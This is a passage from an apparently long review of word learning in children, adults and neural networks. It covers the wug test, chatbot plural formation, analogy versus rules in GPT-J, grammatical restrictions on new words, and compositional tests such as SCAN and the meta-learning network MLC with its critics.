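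Part of the result might also have a simpler explanation, since the exercises put several uses of a word into one sequence. Chan's experiments had already linked such bursts to in-context learning. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition within a sequence made in-context learning appear about four times sooner in one task, but too much repetition led to solutions that generalised poorly. To separate the effect of grouping the sentences from that of the placeholder, researchers could train one model on five sentences about "ski" with the placeholder, another on the same five sentences with "ski" left in, and a third on the sentences in their original places.

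Minnow's exercises mark an unfamiliar word and put together sentences that use it from many conversations. Children don't get such prepared exercises, but they hear something similar when a parent keeps talking about the same thing. Nencheva, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Word Repetition and Isolation are Intertwined in Children's Early Language Experiences*, quote a parent who says "How about you count your monkeys" and soon afterwards "Put the monkeys in the barrel". They analysed about 430,000 utterances by caregivers of children aged nine to 30 months, looking for places where a caregiver said the same noun at least three times within six utterances. These clusters contained 31% of the nouns said in isolation and 24% of those in longer utterances. Other uses were much further apart, since the average distance to the nearest repetition was about 28 utterances. *InCHORRRuS*, a review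 of how adults communicate with infants, describes similar bursts in play, singing and the naming of objects.

So part of a child's input resembles Minnow's training. But Nencheva and colleagues studied nouns that children learn early, such as "elephant", while Minnow's practice words were the less common ones. A parent's sentences about toy monkeys also give less varied information than sentences from five different conversations. The child has the monkeys in front of her, though, and may learn more from them than from any of the sentences.

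Models might be able to practise learning without real sentences. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that trained on a new artificial language in every sequence, so it could never memorise one. Its training included no natural language, yet it learned to predict natural language from the text in its context. This extends Minnow's idea from single words to whole languages, but predicting the next piece of a text falls far short of knowing what its words refer to.

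Minnow doesn't test that knowledge either, because it uses only text. Tür and colleagues, who cite Minnow, tested new names with pictures and included human participants, but they used existing vision-language models without training them on word-learning exercises.

The model also loses what it learned about "ski" once the prompt is gone, and it can't learn a second word alongside the first because both would need the same placeholder. *Cortex* (2026) calls this kind of loss "memory failure" and studies a remedy in which the weights are updated to keep the benefit of the prompt without losing the model's other abilities. A Minnow model would need a similar step, and probably a separate token for each word, before anyone could give it a delayed test like Carey and Bartlett's.

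Nobody gave Minnow's tests to people, so there are no human scores to compare with the 72% and 77%. Adults could easily take the four-way test, both with "dax" in the sentences and with the word deleted, and so could the small models. The difference between the adults' two scores would show how much they gain from the word itself.

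## Grammar for a new word: the wug test and its successors

People can often put a new word into forms they have never heard. Someone who learns from one sentence that a fake watch is a "swiz" can talk about a shop that sells "swizzes". They get the word's rough meaning from the sentence and its plural from their experience with other English words. Tests of grammar therefore measure what a learner already knows about the language, largely apart from what the new word means.

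### The wug test

The best-known test of this kind is in Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). She showed a child a picture of a birdlike animal and said "This is a wug." Then she pointed to a picture of two of them and waited for the child to finish "There are two …". This is a one-shot test because the child had heard "wug" once, although the child had to remember the word for only a few seconds.

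Berko tested 61 first graders aged five and a half to seven, as well as preschoolers aged four and five. Twelve adults, all college graduates, set the standard for a correct answer.

| What the child had to form | Made-up words | Real words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plural with an s or z sound | wug 91%, lun 86%, tor 85%, kra 79% | |
| Plural with an extra syllable | tass 36%, gutch 36%, kazh 31%, niz 28% | glass 91% |
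| "-ing" form | zib 90% | |
| Past tense with a t or d sound | bing 78%, gling 77%, rick 73%, spow 52% | |
| Past tense with an extra syllable | mot 33%, bod 31% | melt 73% |

A child who says "wugs" can't be repeating a plural she has memorised, so she must have some general way of forming plurals. But she may not have the whole adult rule. English plurals end in an s sound ("hops"), a z sound ("bids") or an extra syllable ("glasses"). After the g in "wug", only the z sound is possible in English, so the child just has to know that some hissing sound belongs there. After a vowel, both sounds are possible, so with "kra" she has to choose between them. Children did slightly but reliably worse on "kra".

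Children found it much harder to form plurals that add a syllable. Nearly all of them could say "glasses", but only about a third said "tasses", and most of the others said "one tass, two tass". They had apparently stored "glasses" without extending its ending to new words. First graders were not reliably better than preschoolers at adding the syllable, although they scored 97% on "wugs" and preschoolers scored 76%.

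In Berko's wug test, half of the adults gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "bing", by analogy with verbs like "ring" and "cling". Only one of 86 children said "bang". Competent speakers therefore don't always choose the regular ending, which complicates the scoring of later tests. Written tests also miss much of what Berko measured, because "wugs", "biks" and "kras" all add the letter s, although it is pronounced "z" in "wugs" and "kras" and "s" in "biks".

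### Plurals from chatbots

Weissweiler and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, gave a version of the test to ChatGPT-3.5 in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. It did best in German, but it did not match the best human annotator or the strongest specialised system in any of the languages. The German result was surprising because German has many ways to form plurals and the model had presumably seen far more English.

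Two years later, language models scored much closer to people. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT on 30 made-up nouns in each of four languages, and gave the same test to 160 people, 40 per language. People formed the expected plural 85% of the time in English, 91% in Catalan, 95% in Greek and 96% in Spanish. Apart from BERT, the models did about as well overall. ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and the models beat people in English.

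The English result is weak evidence about whether people or models are better at grammar. People made typing errors, and some changed "fomputer" to "computer". The scoring also counted "sungi" as a wrong plural of "sungus", although it follows the pattern of "fungi" and resembles "bung", a form that adults gave in Berko's study. BERT, an older Google model, answered with words like "tree" and "child". It fills a gap with a single token from its vocabulary, and a made-up plural usually needs several, so the format probably made success nearly impossible.

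The made-up nouns were also very close to real ones. Pantelidou and colleagues made them by changing the first consonant of existing words, as in "bocket" and "rospital", and the prompt gave "glorps" as an example. A model could copy the ending of "pockets" without any general rule. The test shows that chatbots can add a regular plural ending to an unfamiliar string of letters, but not how they do it.

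The title's claim about community size is based on four languages. The models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four, and the number of speakers predicted their scores better than a measure of grammatical complexity did. But four languages are too few to separate the effects of these factors from those of other differences between the languages, and the number of speakers is only a rough guide to the amount of training text.

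### Rules, analogies and how often a word occurs

To find out whether a model forms new words by rule or by analogy, researchers need cases where the two give different answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, used nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers made up 50 adjectives with each ending and recorded which noun GPT-J assigned a higher probability. They chose GPT-J, an open model from 2021, because its training text is public.

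They then fitted simpler models to the same text. One derived rules from it. The other stored every adjective and chose the ending used by the most similar ones. For a new adjective x, its score for "-ness" is

S(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ · similarity(x, j),

where j runs over the stored adjectives that take "-ness". There is a matching score for "-ity", and the higher one wins. In one version, each stored word counts once, so fⱼ = 1. In the other, fⱼ is the number of times the noun occurs in the text. Linguists call the first a count of types and the second a count of tokens, in a different sense from a language model's tokens.

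The made-up adjective "pepulative" could become the noun "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness". Counting different words favours "pepulativity", because 88 existing adjectives in "-lative" have a noun in "-ity" and only 27 have one in "-ness". GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", which matches a count of occurrences, since "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text and "manipulativity" only 26.

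For the variable endings, the analogy model that counted occurrences agreed with GPT-J most often, on about 69% of the adjectives in "-ive" and 70% of those in "-ous". The two rule-based versions agreed on 61% to 66%. Because there were only two possible answers, 70% agreement leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained, and for "-ive" the lead over the better rule-based version was too small to be reliable. For "-able" and "-ish", all the models made the same predictions.

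Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about common real nouns than rare ones, even when their endings were completely regular. They conclude that none of these nouns come from a rule, but this goes too far, because a model could have memorized "selfishness" and still use a rule for a new adjective like "friquish". GPT-J's choices on made-up adjectives are better evidence for analogy.

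Twenty-two English speakers judged the same words. On the 100 adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", the analogy model that counted different words matched the majority's choice 70 times, and the version that counted occurrences matched it 61 times. GPT-J averaged 57 matches, and GPT-4, the larger model, only 42. The analogy models' results fit earlier evidence that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, although the two versions differed by only nine words.

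An artificial language can separate the two ways of counting more cleanly. Kathryn Schuler and colleagues (2016) taught people nine made-up nouns. In one condition, five nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the other four each had their own ending. In the other condition, only three took "-ka", but these were the most common nouns, so "-ka" still appeared on most of the plurals people heard.

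Schuler's team wanted to test a proposal by the linguist Charles Yang, that children adopt a rule covering N words only if it has at most

N / ln N

exceptions. For nine nouns the limit is 4.1, so children should adopt "-ka" when there are four exceptions and not when there are six. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, put the same nouns into short English paragraphs and gave them to two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini. The table shows how often each group used "-ka" on new nouns.

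| | Five of nine nouns take "-ka" | Three of nine nouns take "-ka" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of plurals heard with "-ka" | 76% | 59% |
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| gpt-4o | 42% | 5% |

The children behaved as Yang's formula predicts. The adults' responses stayed closer to how often they had heard the ending, which doesn't fully fit the idea that people simply count different words. By this measure, o3-mini resembled the adults. The other model, gpt-4o, was strongly affected by the number of nouns, as the children were, but it never correctly identified "-ka" as the regular ending when Ma and Xu asked about the pattern afterwards.

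These percentages are less precise than they look, because each model's 15 runs per condition used only three different orders of the paragraphs. The models also learned "-ka" from a prompt, whereas GPT-J had learned "-ness" during training. Models can generalise differently from a prompt than from training, so gpt-4o's answers don't contradict the results for GPT-J.

### An irregular pattern in Spanish

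Irregular stems are harder than regular endings. The Spanish verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and in every present subjunctive form, the forms used after expressions of wishing or doubt. The other present-tense forms use "pon-", as in "pones" (you put). Several hundred verbs divide their forms this way, with no apparent reason in their sound or meaning.

In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained small transformers of five designs from scratch on Spanish verbs. They then tested the networks on 15 made-up verbs from a 2015 experiment on 107 Spanish speakers. Both people and networks received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third. The results below come from networks trained on roughly the natural proportion of irregular verbs.

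| | Expected stem in the "I" form | Expected stem in the subjunctive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 37% | 27% to 29% |
| Three designs | 0% to 4% | 79% to 88% |
| Two designs | about half | about half |

The three designs in the middle row ignored the order of grammatical labels such as "singular" and "subjunctive". They learned the whole pattern for real verbs, including verbs left out of their training. But with made-up verbs, they used the special stem in the subjunctive and almost never in the "I" form, while people slightly favoured the "I" form. None of the five designs reproduced the human pattern.

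But people hardly extended the pattern either. They used the expected stem only a third of the time, and the researchers who ran the original experiment argued that the pattern isn't psychologically real for speakers. The made-up verbs also switched between consonants, as in "bus-" and "but-", in ways that Spanish verbs never do. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether the networks failed on the pattern or on the unfamiliar consonants. The study tested small specialised networks, so its title doesn't apply to the chatbots that formed plurals about as accurately as people.

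### Recognising a noun or a verb

Before adding an ending, a learner has to know what kind of word she has met. Kim and Smolensky's test, on which Minnow improved Llama's score, measures this knowledge. They designed it in 2021 for BERT. If the example sentences show that "wug" is a noun and "dax" a verb, and the test sentence has a gap that only a noun can fill, the model passes if

P(wug | sentence) > P(dax | sentence),

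and the inequality should reverse when the gap needs a verb. The new words' embeddings contain no information about their category at first, so a model can succeed consistently only if it connects each new word with a category it formed from other words.

In *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)*, Mortensen, Izrailevitch and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B a simpler test. The questions used made-up words or real words in the wrong category, as in "If I asked you to day it, do I want you to day it?" GPT-4 was almost perfect on most kinds of question. All the models generally did worse on made-up words and misused real words than on ordinary verbs and nouns, but they did about equally well on the first two. However, a model can answer many of these questions by comparing the two halves of the sentence, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it treated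 "day" as a verb.

Categories also determine which words can go together. Ma and Xu repeated a 1988 experiment by Virginia Valian and Seana Coulson, in which one little word, such as "alt", always came before words from one group, and another, such as "erd", came before words from a second group. After 24 example sentences, people quickly learned that a little word comes first. When there were only two little words, so that each occurred often, they also gradually learned which group each went with. Neither gpt-4o nor o3-mini improved during the test. Both rejected every ungrammatical sentence, but gpt-4o also rejected about 40% of the grammatical ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly all the grammatical ones.

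Ma and Xu count gpt-4o as similar to people in the harder version, which had four little words, because it made a similar number of errors. But people's errors were accepting sentences with the wrong pairing, while gpt-4o's were rejecting correct sentences it hadn't seen. In a third experiment, the models judged strings of letters and were told after each one whether they were right. Like people, both models improved with practice and learned the simpler of two grammars more easily.

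Children can also use grammar to work out what a new word means. Letitia Naigles (1990) showed two-year-olds a video of a duck pushing a rabbit into a squat while both animals circled an arm. Some children heard "The duck is gorping the bunny", and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping". Two screens then showed the actions separately, and a voice asked the children to find gorping. Those who had heard the first sentence looked longer at the pushing, and those who had heard the second looked longer at the arm movements.

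Using sentence structure to narrow down a word's meaning is called syntactic bootstrapping. With "prese", adults instead used surrounding words that described a computer. Both of Naigles's sentences mention a duck and a bunny, and the arrangement of the words suggests whether one animal is acting on the other. The structure only partly determines the meaning. "The duck is gorping the bunny" fits tickling as well as pushing, so the video is needed to show which action is meant.

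### Where a new word can't go

Speakers also avoid some combinations that would make sense. English allows "the sleeping cat" and "the cat is asleep", but "the asleep cat" sounds odd. "She gave me the box" is fine, while "She pushed me the box" is doubtful. Nobody lists these restrictions for children, and someone who has just met a new word has no record of which uses of it speakers avoid.

Kanishka Misra and Najoung Kim (2024) studied how networks trained on child-directed speech extend a new verb from one pattern to another. A network given "She pilked the ball to me" might also accept "She pilked me the ball". How readily it did so depended on features of the example sentence, such as whether the recipient was a pronoun or a longer phrase. Misra and Kim present these results as a source of hypotheses to test on people.

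In June 2026, Bonial, Post and colleagues asked in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* what models do without such an example. They first tested whether models can reinterpret a new noun to fit an unusual sentence, a process linguists call coercion. In one story, Jim rinses, corks and lifts a "glempkit", which must be a container, and then sips it. In another, he blends a "tropmir" with milk and spreads it on dough, and then chips it. The first ending is easier to accept, because people often name a container when they mean its contents, as in "drink the bottle".

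Two human annotators preferred the container story in 94% of 60 pairs. Qwen3-32B did so in 85%, GPT-5.4 in 75% and the basic version of Llama-3.1 8B in 65%. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-trained Llama scored between 49% and 60%, where chance is 50%. The conclusion that models interpret such nouns much as people do therefore fits Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 far better than the others. But the two stories in a pair differ in every sentence, so even these two models could prefer one without working out what a glempkit is. Running the test with the new nouns deleted would show how much the nouns affect the preference.

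The second experiment used adjectives like "asleep", which people usually avoid putting before a noun. Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg had shown in 2011 that people partly extend this restriction to made-up adjectives that begin the same way. Bonial and colleagues asked models to choose between "The asneld cat purred" and "The cat that was asneld purred", and did the same with made-up adjectives outside this class, like "blelming". The table shows how often people and models put the adjective before the noun.

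| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, like "sleeping" | Made-up, like "asneld" | Made-up, like "blelming" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (2011) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

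All five models followed the restriction with real adjectives. With made-up ones, the human difference shrank to 26 points, but no model came close to it, and for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek the difference was reversed. GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek could still recognise the category without applying it to their choice, since they sorted the same made-up adjectives into "restricted" and "ordinary" correctly at least 90% of the time when Bonial and colleagues asked them to.

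Bonial and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two sentences is not directly comparable with the sentences people produce themselves, so they compare only the direction and size of the differences. They also plan to try contexts that encourage putting the adjective before the noun, such as a contrast between the black cat and the asneld cat. With 40 choices per cell, the 7.5-point differences for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama are too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the human one, though the results for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek are clearer.

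Qwen3-32B and the basic Llama model went much further in the wrong direction, but the evidence from them is weaker. Bonial and colleagues compared the surprisal of the two sentences and counted the sentence with lower surprisal as the model's choice. With real adjectives, this method nearly always selected the longer sentence, whichever adjective it contained, and only a finer measure revealed the restriction. For the made-up adjectives, they report only the choices from the first method.

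The third experiment used new verbs in contexts showing that each verb meant either selling or giving something, or hauling it. Speakers should accept "Sarah blesped her sister the document" more readily when the verb means selling or giving. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini still showed a difference in this direction, of 12.5 and 22.5 points, while the other models showed little or none. Bonial and colleagues suggest that a restriction tied to meaning may be easier to extend than an arbitrary one, such as the restriction on "asleep". No people took this test, and the expected answers come from earlier research on children and adults.

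Bonial and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a direct training signal for sentences that never occur. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models do avoid "the asleep cat". Whenever some other word follows "the", training slightly lowers the probability of "asleep" in that position. A made-up adjective has had no such training, so the model would have to apply what it learned about "asleep", "afraid" and "alive" to the whole class.

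Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested where such restrictions come from. Children sometimes say things like "Tom laughed me". According to one theory, preemption, they stop because they keep hearing "Tom made me laugh" where "Tom laughed me" would have expressed the same idea. According to a rival theory, entrenchment, hearing "laugh" in any other pattern helps just as much.

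The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 26 million words of conversations between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed either all the sentences with the pattern "made me laugh" or the same number of other sentences with that verb. If the models learned by preemption, removing "made me laugh" should have made "Tom laughed me" more probable, but for most of the verbs this kind of sentence became less probable. A weak effect in the predicted direction appeared only when they removed the pattern for every verb, 7,452 uses in all.

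The likely reason is that verbs such as "boil" occur in both patterns ("She boiled the water", "She got the water to boil"). The models learn that the patterns go together, so training on "made me laugh" makes "laughed me" slightly more probable. Measurements during training support this explanation, since a model's probabilities for both patterns usually moved in the same direction after it trained on a sentence like "made me laugh".

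Another 2026 study, by Guo, Wu and Yiu, reports evidence that language models do show preemption. Wang, Shi and Misra object to its measure, which compares the probability of the unusual sentence with that of its ordinary alternative. Removing "made me laugh" from the training text makes the alternative less probable, so the comparison can change even if the probability the model gives "laughed me" stays the same. Wang, Shi and Misra's own result covers one construction in one small type of model. They suggest using an artificial language to test whether people, too, learn such restrictions from many verbs together.

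## New words in composed instructions: "dax twice"

Someone who learns that "dax" means "hop on one leg" can immediately follow the instructions "dax twice" or "walk to the door and dax", even if she has never heard either before. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn centred a famous criticism of neural networks on this kind of ability, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and they argued that nothing in the design of a neural network explains why. For about thirty years, the argument relied mostly on thought experiments about what people would do.

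### A verb taught on its own

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the "dax" example into a test called SCAN for neural networks. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, trying 180 versions of the networks. The table shows the best average score for each way of dividing the commands.

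| Commands kept for the test | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need the longest action sequences | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The last row is the "dax" test. The training data included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but "jump" only by itself. The networks learned to respond correctly to "jump" but failed at "jump twice".

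"Turn left" was easier because the networks had already produced its action in other commands, such as "walk left", which means turning left and then walking. They had never produced a jump as part of a longer sequence. In one network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" (a similarity of 0.73) and "walk", but the closest representation to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it did not apply what it had learned from "run twice" to "jump twice".

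The frequent repetition of "jump" in training can't have caused the networks' failure, because they did even worse when Lake and Baroni repeated it less often. Repetition was a plausible cause because "jump" made up about a tenth of the 100,000 training trials, always alone. A learner who hears a word that often without ever hearing "twice" after it might reasonably conclude that the two don't go together, much as English speakers avoid "the asleep cat". Training the networks on some combinations did help. After eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network got 38% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88%.

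A small translation experiment had a similar result. Lake and Baroni added "I am daxy" and its French translation to a network's training text 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight sentences like "you are daxy", though it got all eight right with "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions.

Researchers disagreed about what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions (2018)* argues that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed (2019)*, another type of network, the convolutional network, later did better on SCAN, but its errors had no clear pattern, as if it had not fully learned any of the rules. Nobody had yet tested how well people do on such a task without the help of English.

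### Seven words and a row of circles

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, gave 30 American adults a small made-up language in which every instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. Four words name colours and three change what the other words produce. The experimenters shuffled the words and colours for each person. In one version, the language works like this:

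| Word | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dax, wif, lug, zup | Give one red, green, blue or yellow circle | "dax": red |
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep": red, red, red |
| blicket | Puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | "wif blicket dax": green, red, green |
| kiki | Gives everything after it, then everything before it | "dax kiki lug": blue, red |

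Nobody told the participants these rules. They saw 14 examples, including two to introduce each of the last three words, and then had to produce the circles for new instructions. "Zup" had the role of "jump" in SCAN. It appeared only by itself in the examples, but every test instruction included it.

The examples show that "kiki" applies last, so it divides the instruction "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" into two parts. "Zup blicket wif" gives yellow, green, yellow, and "dax fep" gives three reds. "Kiki" puts the second part first, so the answer is red, red, red, yellow, green, yellow. To answer correctly, a person has to use "zup" in a way she has never seen and combine more rules than any example did.

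People gave exactly the right row 84% of the time when a test involved one of the three rule words, and 76% of the time when they had to combine several. On the two longest instructions they scored 72.5%. One of these was easier than it looks, because its only colour word was "zup", so the answer was six yellow circles and their order didn't matter. Recurrent networks that Lake and colleagues trained on the same 14 examples never averaged more than 2.5%.

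The human scores exclude five people who failed simple attention checks, and answers from stages where someone could not reproduce the examples. With everyone included, accuracy was 72%. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so this experiment, like Kucker and Seidler's extension test, did not require people to remember the new words.

### Three assumptions

People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were another colour. When they got "kiki" wrong, they often put the parts in the same order as the words, which in the example above would give yellow, green, yellow, red, red, red.

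Lake and colleagues ran two more experiments to study these habits and identified three assumptions. People expect each word to stand for exactly one circle ("one-to-one"), different words to have different meanings (mutual exclusivity, here without any objects), and the circles to appear in the same order as the words ("iconic concatenation").

In one of these experiments, people learned that "dax" meant red and had to guess what "zup" meant using only red and blue circles. Twenty of 22 gave an answer other than red. People were less consistent in giving different words different meanings when some examples contradicted this pattern or when they had six colours to choose from. They followed word order in 94% of the relevant answers, although no example had shown them how to combine words. When they could give a new word its own meaning only by using more than one circle, they split evenly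 between doing that and reusing a colour that already had a name.

In the other experiment, 29 people saw no examples and guessed what seven instructions such as "fep fep" and "fep wif" might mean. Seventeen gave answers that fit all three assumptions. So people bring these assumptions to the task, although setting out circles in a row to match a row of words may have encouraged two of them. The assumptions are correct for the colour words, such as "dax" and "zup", which makes those words easy to learn. They are wrong for "fep" and "kiki", and they account for many of the errors with the words that aren't colours.

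### Giving the network a dictionary

If the trouble with "jump" is that a network can't separate the word's meaning from the places where it occurred, one remedy is to store the meaning separately. Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, added a dictionary L to a recurrent network, where L(x, w) is the probability that the word x translates as the output symbol w. At each step, the network produces w with probability

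g · P(w) + (1 − g) · Σⱼ aⱼ L(xⱼ, w).

P(w) is the network's ordinary prediction, aⱼ is the attention it gives to the j-th word of the instruction, and g controls how much it relies on each method. The network still has to learn that "fep" means repeating something three times. But once it attends to "zup", the dictionary supplies yellow, even if the network has only produced yellow as a single-symbol output.

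Akyürek and Andreas filled in the dictionary before training. Their simplest rule pairs a word with a symbol if the two occur in exactly the same examples, as "dax" and red do. With this dictionary, the network learned the coloured-circle language from the 14 examples and scored 79%, compared with 81% for people and 0% for the same network without the dictionary. On SCAN's "jump" test, it averaged 92%. The method also helped a little with real text. An English-Chinese translation system using it did better on sentences containing a word seen only once in training, and learned to translate "Saturn" from one example.

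The score depends heavily on how the dictionary gets its entries, and two other standard methods reached only 41% and 51% on the circles. The approach also has a version of people's one-to-one assumption built in by hand, since each entry links one word to one symbol. This assumption is enough to turn a network that learns nothing useful from 14 examples into one that does nearly as well as people, but the results don't show how a learner might acquire it.

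### A new language in every exercise

A network might also acquire such habits through practice. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained a network on SCAN while changing what the verbs meant from one exercise, or "episode", to the next. In one episode, "jump" might mean walking and "run" might mean looking. Each episode included examples that showed the current meanings. In the test, the network received one example of each of the four verbs with its normal meaning, then had to carry out commands like "jump around right twice". It got 99.95% right, while a comparable network with ordinary training got 0.03%.

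This problem was easier than the original one in one important respect, because the practice episodes included commands such as "jump twice". In some of them "jump" had its normal meaning, since Lake left out only the arrangement in which all four verbs had their normal meanings. In a stricter version, with 20 extra verbs and actions, "jump" never had its normal meaning during practice, and the network still got 98.7% right. But in both versions, practice gave the network plenty of evidence that "jump" combined with "twice" as the other verbs did, which the earlier networks had lacked. Practice helped much less with longer action sequences, where the score was 17%.

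Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in Nature, went further and changed the rules as well as the meanings. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Each of 100,000 training episodes had its own randomly generated language with four colour words and three rule words. A small transformer with 1.4 million weights read the examples together with a new instruction, and training adjusted it to reduce

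−log P(answer | instruction, examples).

"Dax" might stand for red in one episode, blue in the next and a rule for repeating things in a third. Like Hill's agent, the network therefore couldn't rely on stored meanings and had to work out each word's meaning from the examples. Minnow, which Lake later helped develop, applies the same idea to English sentences.

Lake and Baroni then tested the network on the language from the 2019 experiment, which they had kept out of training. The network had to learn this language in context from the 14 examples. They also tried two OpenAI language models.

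| Learner | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| People | 80.7% |
| MLC, average of ten training runs | 92.9% |
| MLC, best run | 100% |
| Ordinary transformer trained on the 14 examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, all questions together, examples sorted by length | 58% |
| GPT-4, one question at a time | 39% |
| GPT-4, all questions together, examples in random order | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, examples sorted by length | 27% |

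GPT-4's scores probably understate what it could do. Lake and Baroni limited its answers to 32 tokens for a single question or 256 for all ten, which left little room to work through the rules in writing. People averaged 23 minutes for the whole experiment. But the 58% score is generous, because sorting the questions by answer length gave away some information. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

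### Trained to make mistakes

The title of the Nature paper calls the network's generalisation "human-like", and part of the evidence is that the network made mistakes like people's. When Lake and Baroni sampled from the best run's answers instead of taking the most probable one, the network was right 82.4% of the time, close to people's 80.7%. Like people, it sometimes gave one circle per word or followed word order where it shouldn't have.

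But it had been trained to do so. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a human-like mistake in a fifth of the training cases, a proportion they chose to match people's error rate. A similar overall score was therefore expected, but the mix of errors matched less well. One-circle-per-word answers made up 56% of the network's errors, compared with 24% of people's.

Lake and Baroni also measured how well models predicted people's answers, by adding up the log probabilities each model gave those answers. Scores closer to zero are better. MLC scored −358, and the version trained only on correct answers scored −497. A hand-written program that had the rules built in and made the same kinds of mistake as people scored −357. MLC's advantage over this program is that it infers the rules itself, but its fit to human errors adds no evidence that people learn in a similar way.

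This objection doesn't apply to the network's accuracy, because the version trained only on correct answers averaged 93.6%.

People's assumptions were also more flexible than the network's. In the tests where people gave a new word its own meaning 68% of the time, a version of MLC did so 98% of the time, whatever the examples showed. It could reproduce the human pattern only after training on answers from those same tests.

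### Where the practice runs out

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that MLC handles a new language only if it resembles the ones in training. On SCAN's "jump" test, a version of the method made errors on 0.22% of commands, but it failed every command that needed a longer action sequence than those in its training. Critics say that it also fails on tasks much closer to its training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy (2025)* reports that the network is unreliable on several examples that require combining rules, and two studies from 2026 give detailed results.

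Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested Lake and Baroni's most accurate network on 100 new instructions in the same coloured-circle language, with every possible assignment of words and colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 instructions, under only some for 24 and under none for 25. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the colour it had seen only by itself was green and 16% when that colour was yellow, although the colours are interchangeable.

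Goodale and Mascarenhas most emphasize the instruction "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network got right in only 46% of cases, or 64% when the examples came in a different order for each test. It had no trouble with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". They compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not the same sentence with other names. The comparison is too harsh, because the answer to the second instruction is six yellow circles, which a network could produce without reversing anything. Still, 46% is a poor score for an instruction that uses only familiar kinds of rule.

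The network also could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", since every rule in its training had produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that repeated something four times. These networks did not reliably learn "four times" from examples, even though their training included rules for three and five.

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026), Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues examined what the training had covered. Of 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network's progress, 178 used a combination of three rule types that also occurred in training. The network's accuracy fell from 98% on two-word instructions to 65% on eight-word ones, all within the lengths it had practised. People also did worse on longer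 instructions, so this decline alone doesn't distinguish the network from people.

Their test of a colour word that meant two colours is more revealing. In one language, the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network could reproduce every example, but when asked for "dax" alone it gave a single circle, and it never recovered a two-circle meaning in any such test. Every colour word in its training had meant exactly one circle, and it treated this one-to-one mapping, which people only prefer, as a fixed rule. People who were shown that a word stood for two or three circles could usually combine it with other words, though that experiment did not require them to infer its meaning.

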